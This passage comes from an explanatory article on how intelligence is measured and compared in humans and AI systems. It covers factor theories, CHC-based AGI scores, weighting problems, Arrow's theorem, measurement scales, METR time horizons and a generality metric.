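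When two models have different strengths, their order can also depend on which benchmarks Epoch includes. Ho and colleagues admit that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would make it count roughly twice. A developer whose model is good at coding would benefit from an index with many coding benchmarks. Legg and Hutter's measure has the same problem with weights, but the problem is milder in Epoch's index because the benchmarks correlate so strongly.

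The order of models on the ECI is more reliable than the spacing between them. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the ECI to IQ, where a rise from 115 to 130 isn't necessarily the same increase in ability as a rise from 85 to 100. The spacing depends on the curve the statistician assumes, and a different curve could stretch the top of the scale and squeeze the bottom without changing the order. We should therefore be more confident that Claude Fable 5.2 ranks above Claude Fable 5 than that the gap between them is 65% as large as the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

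## Intelligence as a set of interacting abilities

Two models with the same score on the Epoch Capabilities Index can be good at different things, and so can two people with the same IQ. This suggests that intelligence is a set of abilities, such as memory, reasoning and vision. People who hold this view may mean only that there are several abilities. They may also think that the abilities form a hierarchy, or that intelligent behaviour comes from how the abilities interact. Someone can accept any one of these claims and reject another.

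### Several abilities, and a hierarchy of them

The American psychologist L. L. Thurstone thought that Spearman's single factor hid several abilities. In *Primary Mental Abilities* (1938), he analysed university students' scores on 56 tests and identified seven abilities, including verbal comprehension, number, spatial visualisation, memory and reasoning. Factor analysis can describe the same correlations with one large factor and some small ones, or with several factors of similar size, and both descriptions may fit equally well. Thurstone's data therefore contradicted Spearman's less directly than the seven abilities suggest. When Thurstone later tested schoolchildren, his primary abilities correlated with one another, and he accepted that a general factor could explain this.

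Raymond Cattell distinguished fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, from crystallised intelligence, the knowledge a person has built up. His student John Horn extended the list to nine or ten broad abilities. John Carroll then re-analysed 461 sets of test data and, in *Human Cognitive Abilities* (1993), arranged the results in a three-level hierarchy with g, a single general ability, at the top. Psychologists later merged this work into the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, or CHC, which most major intelligence tests now follow. The merger hides the fact that Carroll thought the evidence for g was overwhelming, while Horn always denied that it existed.

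A hierarchy like Carroll's shows which test scores correlate, but not whether the abilities affect one another. Cattell, however, thought that people with more fluid intelligence build up knowledge faster.

### Gardner's separate intelligences

Howard Gardner went further than Thurstone in *Frames of Mind* (1983), describing separate intelligences for language, logic and mathematics, space, music, bodily movement, understanding other people and understanding oneself. He later added one for the natural world. He defined an intelligence as a potential to process information in ways that a culture values, so he also saw intelligence as potential.

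Gardner based his list on eight criteria rather than deriving it from test scores. The criteria include whether brain damage can destroy an ability while sparing others and whether some people are exceptional at it but ordinary at everything else. He concluded that the intelligences are relatively independent, so a person's strength in one does little to predict their strength in the others.

The positive manifold is the main evidence against Gardner's view that the intelligences are largely independent. For *Beyond g* (2006), Beth Visser, Michael Ashton and Philip Vernon gave 200 adults two tests for each of his eight intelligences. The tests of language, logic, space, the natural world and understanding other people all had substantial loadings on one general factor. The tests of music, bodily movement and self-understanding were less closely related to it. Gardner may therefore be right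 that musical ability is fairly separate, but people who are good with words tend to be good with numbers and shapes.

Gardner replied that tests like these rely on language and logic whatever they are supposed to measure, so they would correlate even if the intelligences were independent. He would rather watch how someone finds their way around an unfamiliar place than give them a spatial puzzle. He accepts that g exists as a finding about tests, but doubts that it matters much outside school and similar settings. He has a point about some of the tests, since a written quiz about other people's feelings is partly a test of reading. But spatial puzzles that use hardly any words also correlate with vocabulary. Until someone builds the tests Gardner would prefer, there is little evidence that scores on them would be independent.

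Evidence from brain damage shows that a person can lose one ability and keep another, but not that the two are uncorrelated in healthy people. In 1953 a surgeon removed part of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy. Molaison could form almost no lasting memories afterwards, yet he could still reason well enough to score 112 on an IQ test two years later. Similarly, a car's engine and brakes can fail separately, even though expensive cars tend to have better versions of both.

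### Correlations without a general cause

If the abilities are separate, the correlation between test scores needs an explanation. Krakauer points to three theories in which the general factor summarizes test scores but is not a cause.

Godfrey Thomson proposed the oldest of them in 1916. Suppose the mind has 100 independent elements, and each test score is the sum of 50 of them, chosen at random. Each element in one test has an even chance of also being in another, so two tests share 25 elements on average. If every element has a variance of 1, each test has a variance of 50, and the covariance of the two tests, which measures how far they vary together, is 25. Their correlation is then

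25 / √(50 × 50) = 0.5

although there is no general ability anywhere in the model. The exact overlap varies by chance, but it will usually be between 20 and 30 elements, which gives correlations between 0.4 and 0.6.

More generally, if one test uses a share p of the elements and another uses a share q, their correlation is about √p × √q, where √p and √q correspond to the loadings in Spearman's rule. Tests built in Thomson's way would therefore roughly pass the check that Spearman's figures for classics, French, mathematics and music passed, so that check can't establish whether there is a general cause. The weakness of Thomson's model is that nobody has identified the elements, which makes it easy to fit to almost any set of positive correlations.

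Han van der Maas and colleagues explained the correlations by growth instead. In *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), they borrowed the idea of mutualism from ecology, where two species may each help the other to thrive. A child who knows more words can follow more explanations, and a child who reasons well can work out what new words mean. Their equation for the growth of ability i is

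dx_i/dt = a_i x_i (1 − x_i/K_i) + a_i Σ M_ij x_i x_j / K_i

where the sum runs over all the other abilities j. Here x_i is the current level of the ability, a_i is how fast it grows, and K_i is the limit it would reach without help from other abilities. M_ij is how much ability j helps ability i. The first part of the equation describes growth that slows down as the ability approaches its limit, and the second part adds the help. Growth stops when

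x_i = K_i + Σ M_ij x_j

so an ability ends up above its own limit by an amount that depends on the others.

For example, suppose there are only two abilities, vocabulary and reasoning, and each helps the other with M = 0.5. Four children each have a different combination of low and high limits on the two abilities.

| | Vocabulary limit | Reasoning limit | Final vocabulary | Final reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
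| Child 1 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| Child 2 | 6 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| Child 3 | 12 | 6 | 20 | 16 |
| Child 4 | 12 | 12 | 24 | 24 |

The limits are uncorrelated, but the final abilities have a correlation of 0.8. If a tutor raised the first child's vocabulary limit from 6 to 12, the child's reasoning would also improve, reaching 16 instead of 12, and the child would end up like the third.

There is some evidence that abilities help one another develop. Rogier Kievit and colleagues reported in 2017 that, among 785 people aged 14 to 25, those who began with better vocabularies later gained more in reasoning, and those who began with better reasoning gained more in vocabulary. But Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme reviewed experiments on working-memory training in 2016 and found that people improved at the tasks they practised, with no convincing gains in reasoning. Perhaps a few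 weeks of practice is too short, or working memory helps reasoning less than vocabulary does. Still, if every ability strongly helped every other, the experiments should have shown clearer gains in reasoning.

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed process overlap theory in 2016. A vocabulary test and a spatial test need different specialised processes, but both also need some executive processes, such as keeping the goal in mind and ignoring distractions. Being good at one kind of process can't make up for being bad at the other. Leaving out most of the detail, this means that

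chance of solving an item = chance that the executive processes are good enough × chance that the specialised processes are good enough

Suppose someone's executive processes are good enough for 50% of the items on a vocabulary test and a spatial test, and their specialised processes are good enough for 90%. They will solve 45% of the items on each test. Improving their executive processes from 50% to 90% would raise both scores to 81%. A perfect vocabulary would raise the vocabulary score only to 50% and leave the spatial score unchanged.

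This theory also predicts stronger correlations between tests among people with low scores, because weak executive processes hold them back on every test. Several studies have found that pattern. A defender of g could say that processes needed in nearly every test amount to a general cause. Kovacs and Conway would answer that there are several such processes and that different tests draw on different ones, so there is no single quantity that a person has more or less of.

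Any of these explanations could also apply to AI benchmarks. Tests of mathematics and programming may draw on some of the same material, learning to program may help a model reason, and many long tasks require a model to keep track of what it is doing.

### Sums and bottlenecks

If abilities interact, the value of improving one depends on how good the others are. An assistant that answers questions about long reports might read the relevant passage correctly 90% of the time, remember it when needed 30% of the time, and reason correctly about it 90% of the time. Its developer can improve either reasoning or memory by ten percentage points.

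| | Average of the three | Weakest component | Chance that all three work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 70% | 30% | 24% |
| Reasoning improved to 100% | 73% | 30% | 27% |
| Memory improved to 40% | 73% | 40% | 32% |

The average rises equally either way, but the users would much prefer the better memory. The last column applies if the three kinds of failure are independent and the assistant cannot work around them.

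Vision seems to have been a bottleneck of this kind for language models. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, report that models did worse than most people on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of reasoning about visual patterns. When given the same problems in words, the best models scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people. An engineer also found that enlarging the ARC-AGI puzzles, without changing their logic, made models do much worse. So a low score on a reasoning test may be due to poor vision, and a developer could raise the score without improving the model's reasoning.

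### Ten domains and a score of 57%

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses CHC to profile AI systems. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that can match or exceed the cognitive breadth and depth of a well-educated adult. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), one version of CHC lists sixteen broad abilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch. They divided the rest into ten domains worth ten points each.

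| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Ten of the thirty points that GPT-5 gained over GPT-4 came from seeing and hearing, which the tested version of GPT-4 couldn't do. Neither model scored anything for storing new long-term memories. Both lost points on retrieval, which is a separate domain, for confidently stating false information.

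Hendrycks and colleagues calculate the total as a sum, but they think the abilities interact. They compare a mind to an engine that is only as good as its weakest parts. They also describe "capability contortions", in which a system uses one strength to cover for a weakness. For example, a model with no long-term memory can read a whole project's files into its context window each time, and a model that recalls facts unreliably can search for them. In their view, these workarounds create an illusion of general ability and fail when a task builds up weeks of context.

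They are right to warn about the drawbacks and limits of workarounds, but "illusion" is too harsh. The accountant's spreadsheets make up for a memory that couldn't hold thousands of figures, and we don't call her work an illusion. A system that reliably finishes a month-long job by keeping good notes has the capability to do that job with notes. Workarounds also show that a weak component isn't always a bottleneck.

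Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that adding up the domains lets a system make up for having no memory by being very good at mathematics. He replaces the average of the n domain scores s with a family of averages:

M_p = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s_n^p) / n]^(1/p)

When p is 1, M_p is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores count for more. As p approaches 0, M_p approaches the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the n scores. At −1 it is the harmonic mean, and for very large negative p it is close to the lowest score. Fourati's overall measure averages M_p over all values of p from −1 to 1.

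| | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Fourati's measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 16 | 0 | 24 |

Fourati used an earlier total of 58 for GPT-5. The 16 in the table is an artefact of how he handles zeros. GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, which would make its geometric mean zero, so he replaces zeros with a very small number. If that number were a hundred times smaller, the 16 would be about 10. The geometric mean is also extremely sensitive to small gains from zero. If GPT-5 had scored 3 out of 10 for memory storage, its ordinary average would have risen from 57 to 60, while its geometric mean, calculated without replacing zeros, would have risen from 0 to 54.

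Fourati supports his measure by pointing out that GPT-5's score of 24% is closer than 58% to the 10% to 18% that versions of the model scored on ARC-AGI-2. But these percentages come from unrelated scales, so there is no particular reason they should agree.

A strict bottleneck also gives the wrong answer for people. Someone who is completely deaf scores zero for auditory processing, so her geometric mean would be zero even if she were a brilliant historian. Molaison's would have been close to zero because of his amnesia, though he could still reason well. The amnesia did prevent him from living independently. A missing ability limits the tasks that can't be done without it. How much this matters overall depends on how many such tasks there are, which neither the sum nor the geometric mean takes into account.

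### What has happened since GPT-5

There seems to be no official score for any model newer than GPT-5. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' page for their framework still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November 2026, relied on the 2025 scores. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd expects GPT-5.4 to do better, especially on memory, with a harness that lets it act as an agent.

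Some of the gaps have narrowed. Khoja and Hiscott called visual induction (working out a rule from images) the main barrier to a perfect reasoning score, and noted that models were still below human level on ARC-AGI. GPT-6.2 has since come close to full marks on all three versions of that test. Khoja, who helped write *A Definition of AGI*, had predicted a 50% chance that some company would release a model scoring above 95 in total by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note, Khoja was more confident in that forecast because of newer models. Khoja and Hiscott thought long-term memory was the only gap that would take a breakthrough rather than ordinary engineering.

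Newer models also have uneven results. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists scores for GPT-6 Astra that include 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (very difficult mathematics problems), 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (computer use) and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These scores don't make an ability profile, though, because the tests may differ in difficulty. We need a common scale to say that Astra is weaker at one thing than another.

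### DeepMind's ten faculties and the comparison with people

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring AI systems against people. Its framework, from Google DeepMind, has eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions. Two composite faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. The composites partly address the problem of interaction, because a system could do well on every basic faculty and still be bad at using them together.

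The comparison has three stages:

1. Testers give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty, using questions that it can't have seen in training.
2. A representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education does the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools.
3. For each faculty, testers work out what percentage of the people the system beat. The ten percentages form its profile.

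This fills a gap in the approach of Hendrycks and colleagues, who let graders judge for themselves whether a system can do each task and who say that a score of 100 means mastery of everything tested. Many well-educated adults would presumably score lower than 100.

According to Burnell and colleagues, a system that falls below the human median on even one faculty has significant weaknesses. By that standard, most people have significant weaknesses too. If ten abilities were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. If every pair correlated at 0.5 and the scores followed a normal distribution, one in eleven would be. A machine that beat the median on all ten faculties would therefore have a more even profile than most people in the sample. This doesn't make the standard bad, since people with different strengths can help one another, but it makes being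 "human-level" more demanding than being like a typical human.

Burnell and colleagues propose testing the whole system, including its built-in tools. They admit this makes some results hard to interpret. If a system can search the internet during a history test, the test no longer measures its memory.

The framework is still a plan, and its only profiles so far are of imaginary systems. Several of the faculties don't yet have good tests. In March 2026, Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced a competition with $200,000 in prizes for tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, where they thought the gaps were largest.

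### Whether a list drawn from people fits machines

CHC comes from studying how people differ, so it can miss abilities that nearly everyone has. Almost every adult can remember a conversation from this morning, so a psychologist designing an intelligence test has no reason to check for this, but someone testing a language model does. Hendrycks and colleagues caught this gap because people also differ in how well they store new memories, but they may have missed other gaps. The DeepMind list is a little less likely to miss such abilities, since it also draws on experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients.

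A test that measures a particular ability in people may measure something else in a machine. Repeating a list of digits is hard for a person because human working memory holds only a few items. A language model has the whole list in its input and only has to copy it. Its perfect score doesn't show that it can work with several ideas at once, as a person's might.

The differences between machines don't seem to follow the human pattern either, since Ilić and Gignac couldn't fit factors like those of CHC to language models' scores. Machines also have abilities that aren't on any human list. Burnell and colleagues mention producing images directly and sensing distance by laser. Language models take in text without seeing or hearing it, which the DeepMind framework counts as a form of perception, although people have nothing quite like it.

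None of this is a serious problem if we want to know whether a machine can do everything that people can do. A list of human abilities is right for that purpose, as long as the tests work. It is less suitable for finding out how a machine works or predicting where it will fail. A low total also doesn't show that a machine is weak, because the machine could be extraordinarily good at things that aren't on the list.

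The labels can also be too broad. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested the creativity of language models, which neither framework counts as a separate ability. Kimi K2.5 came first for creative problem solving but wasn't in the top five for anything else. Gemma 4 31B came ninth overall but was in the top five for science and technology, figurative language and humour. A single score for creativity would have hidden these differences, just as a single score for intelligence hides the difference between memory and reasoning.

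### Whether equal weights can be defended

Hendrycks and colleagues give every domain ten points to reward breadth, but accept that other weights could be reasonable. Equal weights are simple, and they make it harder for a developer to choose weights that favour its own model. They also do little harm when the scores correlate strongly, as they do in Epoch's index.

GPT-5's domain scores ranged from 0 to 10, so its total depended heavily on the weights. Doubling the weights of knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics would have raised the total from 57% to 66%. Doubling the weights of the three memory domains instead would have lowered it to 50%.

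The score under equal weighting also depends on how the abilities are divided. CHC usually treats storing and retrieving long-term memories as one broad ability. Hendrycks and colleagues split it in two, which doubles its weight. If they had kept it as one domain out of nine, GPT-5 would have scored 61%. The weights within the domains are harder to defend. A natural-sounding voice that keeps up with a conversation is worth three points, while knowledge of physics, chemistry and biology together is worth two.

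*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) fairly assesses what CHC contributes. Psychologists drew up the theory for other purposes, so people arguing about AGI can't quietly change it to suit themselves. But they still have to decide how to adapt the tests, how much weight to give each domain and how to combine the scores, because the theory doesn't settle those choices.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also takes its domains from CHC, but it gives half the weight to sensing and moving and divides the other half among quantitative, fluid, visual and verbal reasoning. A chatbot that scored 80% on each kind of reasoning would get 40% overall because it has no body, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues wouldn't deduct anything for that. The first way of scoring might suit someone buying a warehouse robot, but it would be of little use to someone looking for help with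 a tax return. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the full profile along with the total so that readers can apply their own weights.

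## When one agent is more intelligent than another

People who apply different weights to the same profiles may disagree about which of two machines is more intelligent. Gilbert Ryle would have called that a bad question. In his 1974 paper comparing punsters with drivers, he also argued that it makes no sense to ask how much intelligence anyone has.

### Ryle on "how much?"

Ryle compared intelligence to the efficiency of British Railways, in a passage that appears in course notes from the University of the West Indies. We can compare this year's trains with last year's, or with Belgium's, for punctuality, accidents or the clarity of the timetable, and we can often do so in numbers. But Ryle denied that these comparisons "congregate into a stock or pool" that has a size. His argument is roughly this:

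1. "How much?" makes sense only for things that form a stock, like the water in a reservoir.
2. "Intelligence" is a generic word for many different things, which people acquire, use and lose in different ways.
3. These things don't add up to a stock.
4. So a person's intelligence has no size, either absolute or relative to someone else's.

Ryle made a similar point about where intelligence comes from. The rivers that feed a reservoir all contribute water, so we can compare their contributions. But nobody can say what fraction of a railway's efficiency comes from nationalisation and what fraction from electricity. Dividing one person's intelligence into a part from genes and a part from upbringing would be equally hopeless. This objection doesn't apply to estimates of heritability, which divide up the variation in a population.

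Even if efficiency has no size, we can sometimes rank railways by it. The Belgian railway, for example, is more efficient than another if its trains are more punctual and have fewer accidents, its timetables are clearer, and it does at least as well in every other way that matters. Ryle could accept this and still deny that we can say how much more efficient it is. But people who ask which of two machines is more intelligent often want only a ranking.

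A generic word can also have a single meaning. The West Indies notes point out that a quick marathon takes much longer than a slow 1,000 metres, yet "quick" means the same for both: taking much less time than is normal for that activity. Adding up two runners' times over several distances would be a poor way to find the quicker one, but we could compare how far each runner was below the normal time for each distance, and intelligence tests do something similar.

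### Dominance and weights

Suppose testers score three agents from 0 to 10 on three abilities.

| | Reasoning | Memory | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| B | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| C | 5 | 3 | 4 |

A and B both dominate C, meaning that each is better than C at everything, so they will have higher totals than C whatever positive weights we choose. Neither A nor B dominates the other, so their order depends on how we combine the scores. *AI Evaluation* (Hernández-Orallo, 2016) describes three common ways to do this: taking the average, the worst result or the best.

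| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total with equal weights | 18 | 19 | 12 |
| Total with reasoning counted twice | 27 | 25 | 17 |
| Weakest ability | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Strongest ability | 9 | 7 | 5 |

The weakest ability matters most if a job requires all three, and the strongest matters most if we can choose a job to suit the agent. If we compare weighted totals instead, A is ahead of B when reasoning counts for more than four thirds as much as each of the other abilities, so we may not need an exact weight to decide which agent is ahead.

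Some real systems dominate others. GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 in all ten domains that Hendrycks and colleagues tested, and higher in seven of them. GPT-5 would therefore have the higher weighted average under any choice of positive weights, even if people disagree about whether the domains deserve equal weights.

Whether one agent dominates another depends on which abilities are on the list. If we divided vision into reading charts and recognising faces, C might turn out to be better than A at recognising faces, and A would no longer dominate C. Longer lists make dominance rarer. With ten independent abilities, one agent would dominate the other in one of every 512 randomly chosen pairs. If every two of those abilities instead correlated at 0.5 and the scores followed a normal distribution, this would happen in two of every eleven pairs. The positive manifold therefore lets us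 rank many more pairs of agents without choosing weights, but in this example neither agent would dominate in most pairs, as with A and B.

### Arrow's theorem

Philosophers of language have studied the same problem in words such as "healthy", "athletic" and "intelligent", which depend on several dimensions at once. D'Ambrosio and Hedden (2023), in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, ask what rule could take us from the separate dimensions to an overall comparison. They borrow a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved about combining people's preferences. If abilities take the place of voters and agents take the place of candidates, the theorem concerns six conditions:

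- Each ability supplies only an order. We know who has the better memory, but not by how much, and we can't compare a lead in memory with a lead in vision.
- The result is a complete and consistent ranking, possibly with ties. If D ranks at least as high as E, and E at least as high as F, then D ranks at least as high as F.
- The rule works for every possible combination of levels.
- An agent that is better than another at everything ranks higher.
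- The order of two agents depends only on their own levels, not on anyone else's.
- No single ability always decides who ranks higher.

Each condition looks reasonable, but Arrow's theorem implies that no rule can satisfy them all if there are at least three agents to rank.

Two obvious rules for comparing agents' intelligence go wrong. One is majority rule, under which an agent is more intelligent than another if it is better at more of the abilities.

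| | Reasoning | Memory | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| E | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| F | 1 | 2 | 3 |

D beats E on reasoning and vision, E beats F on reasoning and memory, and F beats D on memory and vision. So D is more intelligent than E, E is more intelligent than F, and F is more intelligent than D.

We could instead give an agent a point for every other agent it beats on each ability. If we test only A and B from the earlier example, B wins by two points to one. If we also test two agents that fall between A and B on reasoning and below both on memory and vision, A wins by seven points to six, although neither A nor B has changed. Similarly, if we added up percentiles, like those in Google DeepMind's proposed profiles, the order of two machines could depend on which people were in the sample.

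People use such words without much trouble, so D'Ambrosio and Hedden think we should give up one of the conditions rather than conclude that the words are meaningless. They would keep the requirement that an agent better at everything ranks higher, and they find it implausible that one ability should always determine the ranking.

Some combinations of levels hardly ever occur, so we might not need a rule for every combination. D'Ambrosio and Hedden suggest, for example, that few people have superb verbal intelligence and terrible spatial reasoning. But Arrow's problem often remains even when we exclude some combinations. Excluding them is also harder to justify for machines, because some machines reason well in words and badly about pictures.

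Another option is to accept that some agents can't be ranked against each other. We could say that one agent is at least as intelligent as another only if it is at least as good at every ability, which leaves A and B unranked. D'Ambrosio and Hedden take no official position on whether every two things must be comparable, but they doubt that comparisons fail as often as this rule implies. Majority rule avoids such gaps, but it can rank one agent above a second, the second above a third, and the third above the first. Few philosophers accept such cycles.

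The most promising solution is to use more information than how the agents rank on each ability. If we can compare the size of A's lead in reasoning with the size of B's lead in memory, we can add weighted scores without breaking any of the other conditions. We can also multiply scores if each ability has a true zero and no negative values. Multiplying doesn't require a common unit, because changing the unit for memory changes every agent's product by the same factor. In this example, B's product is 252 and A's is 180, so B ranks higher.

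Whether we add or multiply the scores, we still need to choose the weights. For this reason, D'Ambrosio and Hedden think that comparisons like "more intelligent" are often vague. On their account, a comparison is definitely true if it holds under every acceptable way of combining the dimensions. A is definitely more intelligent than C. Whether B is definitely more intelligent than A depends on which weights are acceptable. If we add scores and agree that reasoning should count between 1 and 1.2 times as much as each other ability, B is definitely more intelligent. If we would also accept counting reasoning twice as much as each other ability, there is no definite answer.

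This seems to describe most disagreements about machines better than Barack and Jaegle's word "incommensurable" does. People can agree on many comparisons while leaving others open, and they can settle some of the open ones by saying what they want the machine for.

D'Ambrosio and Hedden also discuss the linguist Galit Sassoon's proposal to compare people's intelligence by counting the dimensions on which each reaches some threshold. If the threshold were 3 for every ability, A and C would both reach it on three abilities and would be equally intelligent, although A is better at everything. D'Ambrosio and Hedden reasonably reject the proposal because it allows results like this.

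### Order, intervals and ratios

Whether we can add scores, or call one agent twice as intelligent as another, depends on the kind of scale we have.

| Scale | What we can change without losing information | Example | What we can say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Anything that keeps the order | Places in a race | She finished ahead of him |
| Interval | The zero and the unit | Temperature in Celsius | It warmed up twice as much today as yesterday |
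| Ratio | Only the unit | Length | This rope is twice as long as that one |

A temperature of 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. In Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 68 and 50, and 68 is only 1.36 times 50. But a rise from 20°C to 40°C is twice as large as a rise from 10°C to 20°C on either scale.

Suppose the memory scores of 3, 4 and 7 are only ordinal. We could then replace them with 3, 4 and 5 without losing any information. This would lower B's total from 19 to 17, below A's 18. So before we add scores, we need a reason to think the size of the gaps between them is meaningful.

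The scores also have to be comparable across tasks. Hernández-Orallo points out that if one task has a maximum score of 1 and another a maximum of 10,000, the second will dominate the total. We may want this if both scores are in euros, but it is usually unintended.

An agent's profile of abilities may mix different kinds of scale. Memory might be measured by the number of items recalled, while ratings for writing might only rank agents in order. Some theorems suggest that we can't sensibly combine such scales. Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, argue that these theorems assume too restrictive a view of measurement, and that a more flexible view allows many ways of combining the scales. If they are right, we still have to choose one of those ways.

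To say that one agent is twice as intelligent as another, we need a ratio scale, with a zero that means no intelligence and equal steps that represent equal amounts of it. We can check that one rope is twice as long as another by laying two copies of the shorter rope end to end. We have no similar test for intelligence. Two equally good mathematicians may solve more problems together than either could alone, but we can't infer from this what one mathematician with twice the intelligence of either would be like.

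Some definitions give "twice as intelligent" a meaning. On Legg and Hutter's measure, it means twice as much weighted expected reward, although the ratio may change with the weights. On Chollet's measure, it can mean reaching the same skill on an equally difficult task with half as much information. Both ratios are useful, but someone who accepts one definition has no reason to accept the other's ratio. IQ scores and the Epoch Capabilities Index don't support ratios.

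### METR's time horizon

METR, an organisation that tests what AI agents can do, reports models' time horizons, a measure that can meaningfully be doubled. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a four-hour horizon may need only minutes to finish a task that takes a person four hours.

To estimate the horizon, METR tests a model on tasks of different lengths and fits a curve to its results. In one simple version of the curve, the chance of success is

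h / (h + t)

where h is the horizon and t is the time the task takes a person. If the horizon is 60 minutes, the model has an 80% chance of completing a 15-minute task, a 50% chance with a one-hour task and a 20% chance with a four-hour task.

Time horizon measures task length on a ratio scale, because minutes have a true zero and two hours are twice as long as one in any unit. In January, METR (2026) reported that horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months. This is very fast progress, but it doesn't follow that models had become six times as intelligent.

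One reason is that the same model has different horizons for different kinds of task. METR also reported that horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but that horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models saw poorly. If one model doubled its horizon for software and another doubled its horizon for using a computer, we would have to decide how much each kind of task counts before we could say which model had improved more overall.

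Doubling the horizon doesn't double a model's usefulness either. METR points out that when a model needs half as many human interventions, each one may take more work because the model fails in more complicated ways. Some jobs also require success rates above 98%, and a horizon measured at a 50% success rate is little evidence of whether a model can reach them.

The size of the ratio can also depend on which curve the statistician chooses. In March, METR (2026) estimated that, for recent models, other reasonable curves could lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The uncertainty about any one model can be larger still. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. According to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues,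 2026), the capabilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure by November.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects to counting each extra minute of horizon as an equal gain in capability, even if horizons were measured perfectly. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. If every minute counted equally, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. Lewis suggests that the time people need for a task rises exponentially with its difficulty, so steady gains in ability would produce exponential growth in the horizon.

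This shows that a ratio scale for one thing can be a poor scale for another, even when the two always increase together. It doesn't follow that the logarithm of the horizon is the true scale of intelligence, since someone who pays for work by the hour may care more about the horizon in minutes.

A sufficiently capable machine might complete tasks of any length at least half the time, which would make its time horizon infinite. Two machines could both reach this point even if one were much more reliable, and it would be strange to call either infinitely intelligent.

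### Generality apart from capability

Time horizon doesn't measure how sharply a model's success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose two models have horizons of one hour. The first completes nearly every task shorter than that and almost none that are longer, while the second fails many five-minute tasks but completes some that take a day. The first is more predictable and, in one sense, more general.

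Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, propose measuring this separately from capability. They plot an agent's success rate, ψ(h), against the difficulty of the tasks, h. Capability, Ψ, is the area under this curve. Their measure of generality is the reciprocal of the spread S, where

S = √(2M − Ψ²)

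and M is the area under the curve of h × ψ(h), which gives more weight to success on harder tasks. With the same capability, an agent is more general if its successes are on easier tasks.

Four imaginary agents show how this works on tasks with difficulties from 0 to 10.

| | Capability | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Solves everything up to 5 and nothing harder | 5 | 0 |
| Solves half the tasks at every difficulty | 5 | 5 |
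| Solves nothing up to 5 and everything harder | 5 | 7.1 |
| Solves everything up to 10 | 10 | 0 |

An agent with a spread of zero is completely general, even if it can't solve anything above difficulty 5. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues want to allow for an assistant that can do a wide range of simple things and nothing difficult, so an agent can be general in their sense without being clever.

Generality makes agents easier to compare. If two agents are completely general, the more capable one solves everything the other solves. We can then rank them with a single number, without weighting different abilities. No real agent is completely general, but the closer agents come to being so, the less the weights should matter.

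The measure also avoids the mistake of judging generality only by how evenly an agent scores across tasks. In an example from Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, two agents both average 0.625 on six tasks. The first has more even scores, with at least some marks on every task, while the second fails two tasks completely. The second still has the higher generality, because it solves the easy questions in all the subjects and fails only as they get harder, whereas the first fails every question from one subject, including the easy ones.

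An agent can have high capability and still be less general than others. In a test of continuing letter series, two programs built around arithmetic progressions had high capability but were less general than most people, because they solved some difficult series of that kind and failed simple series of other kinds. Among 496 people who solved mazes, capability and generality were almost uncorrelated (0.03). About 13% of them did worse on easy mazes than on hard ones, with difficulty calculated by a formula.

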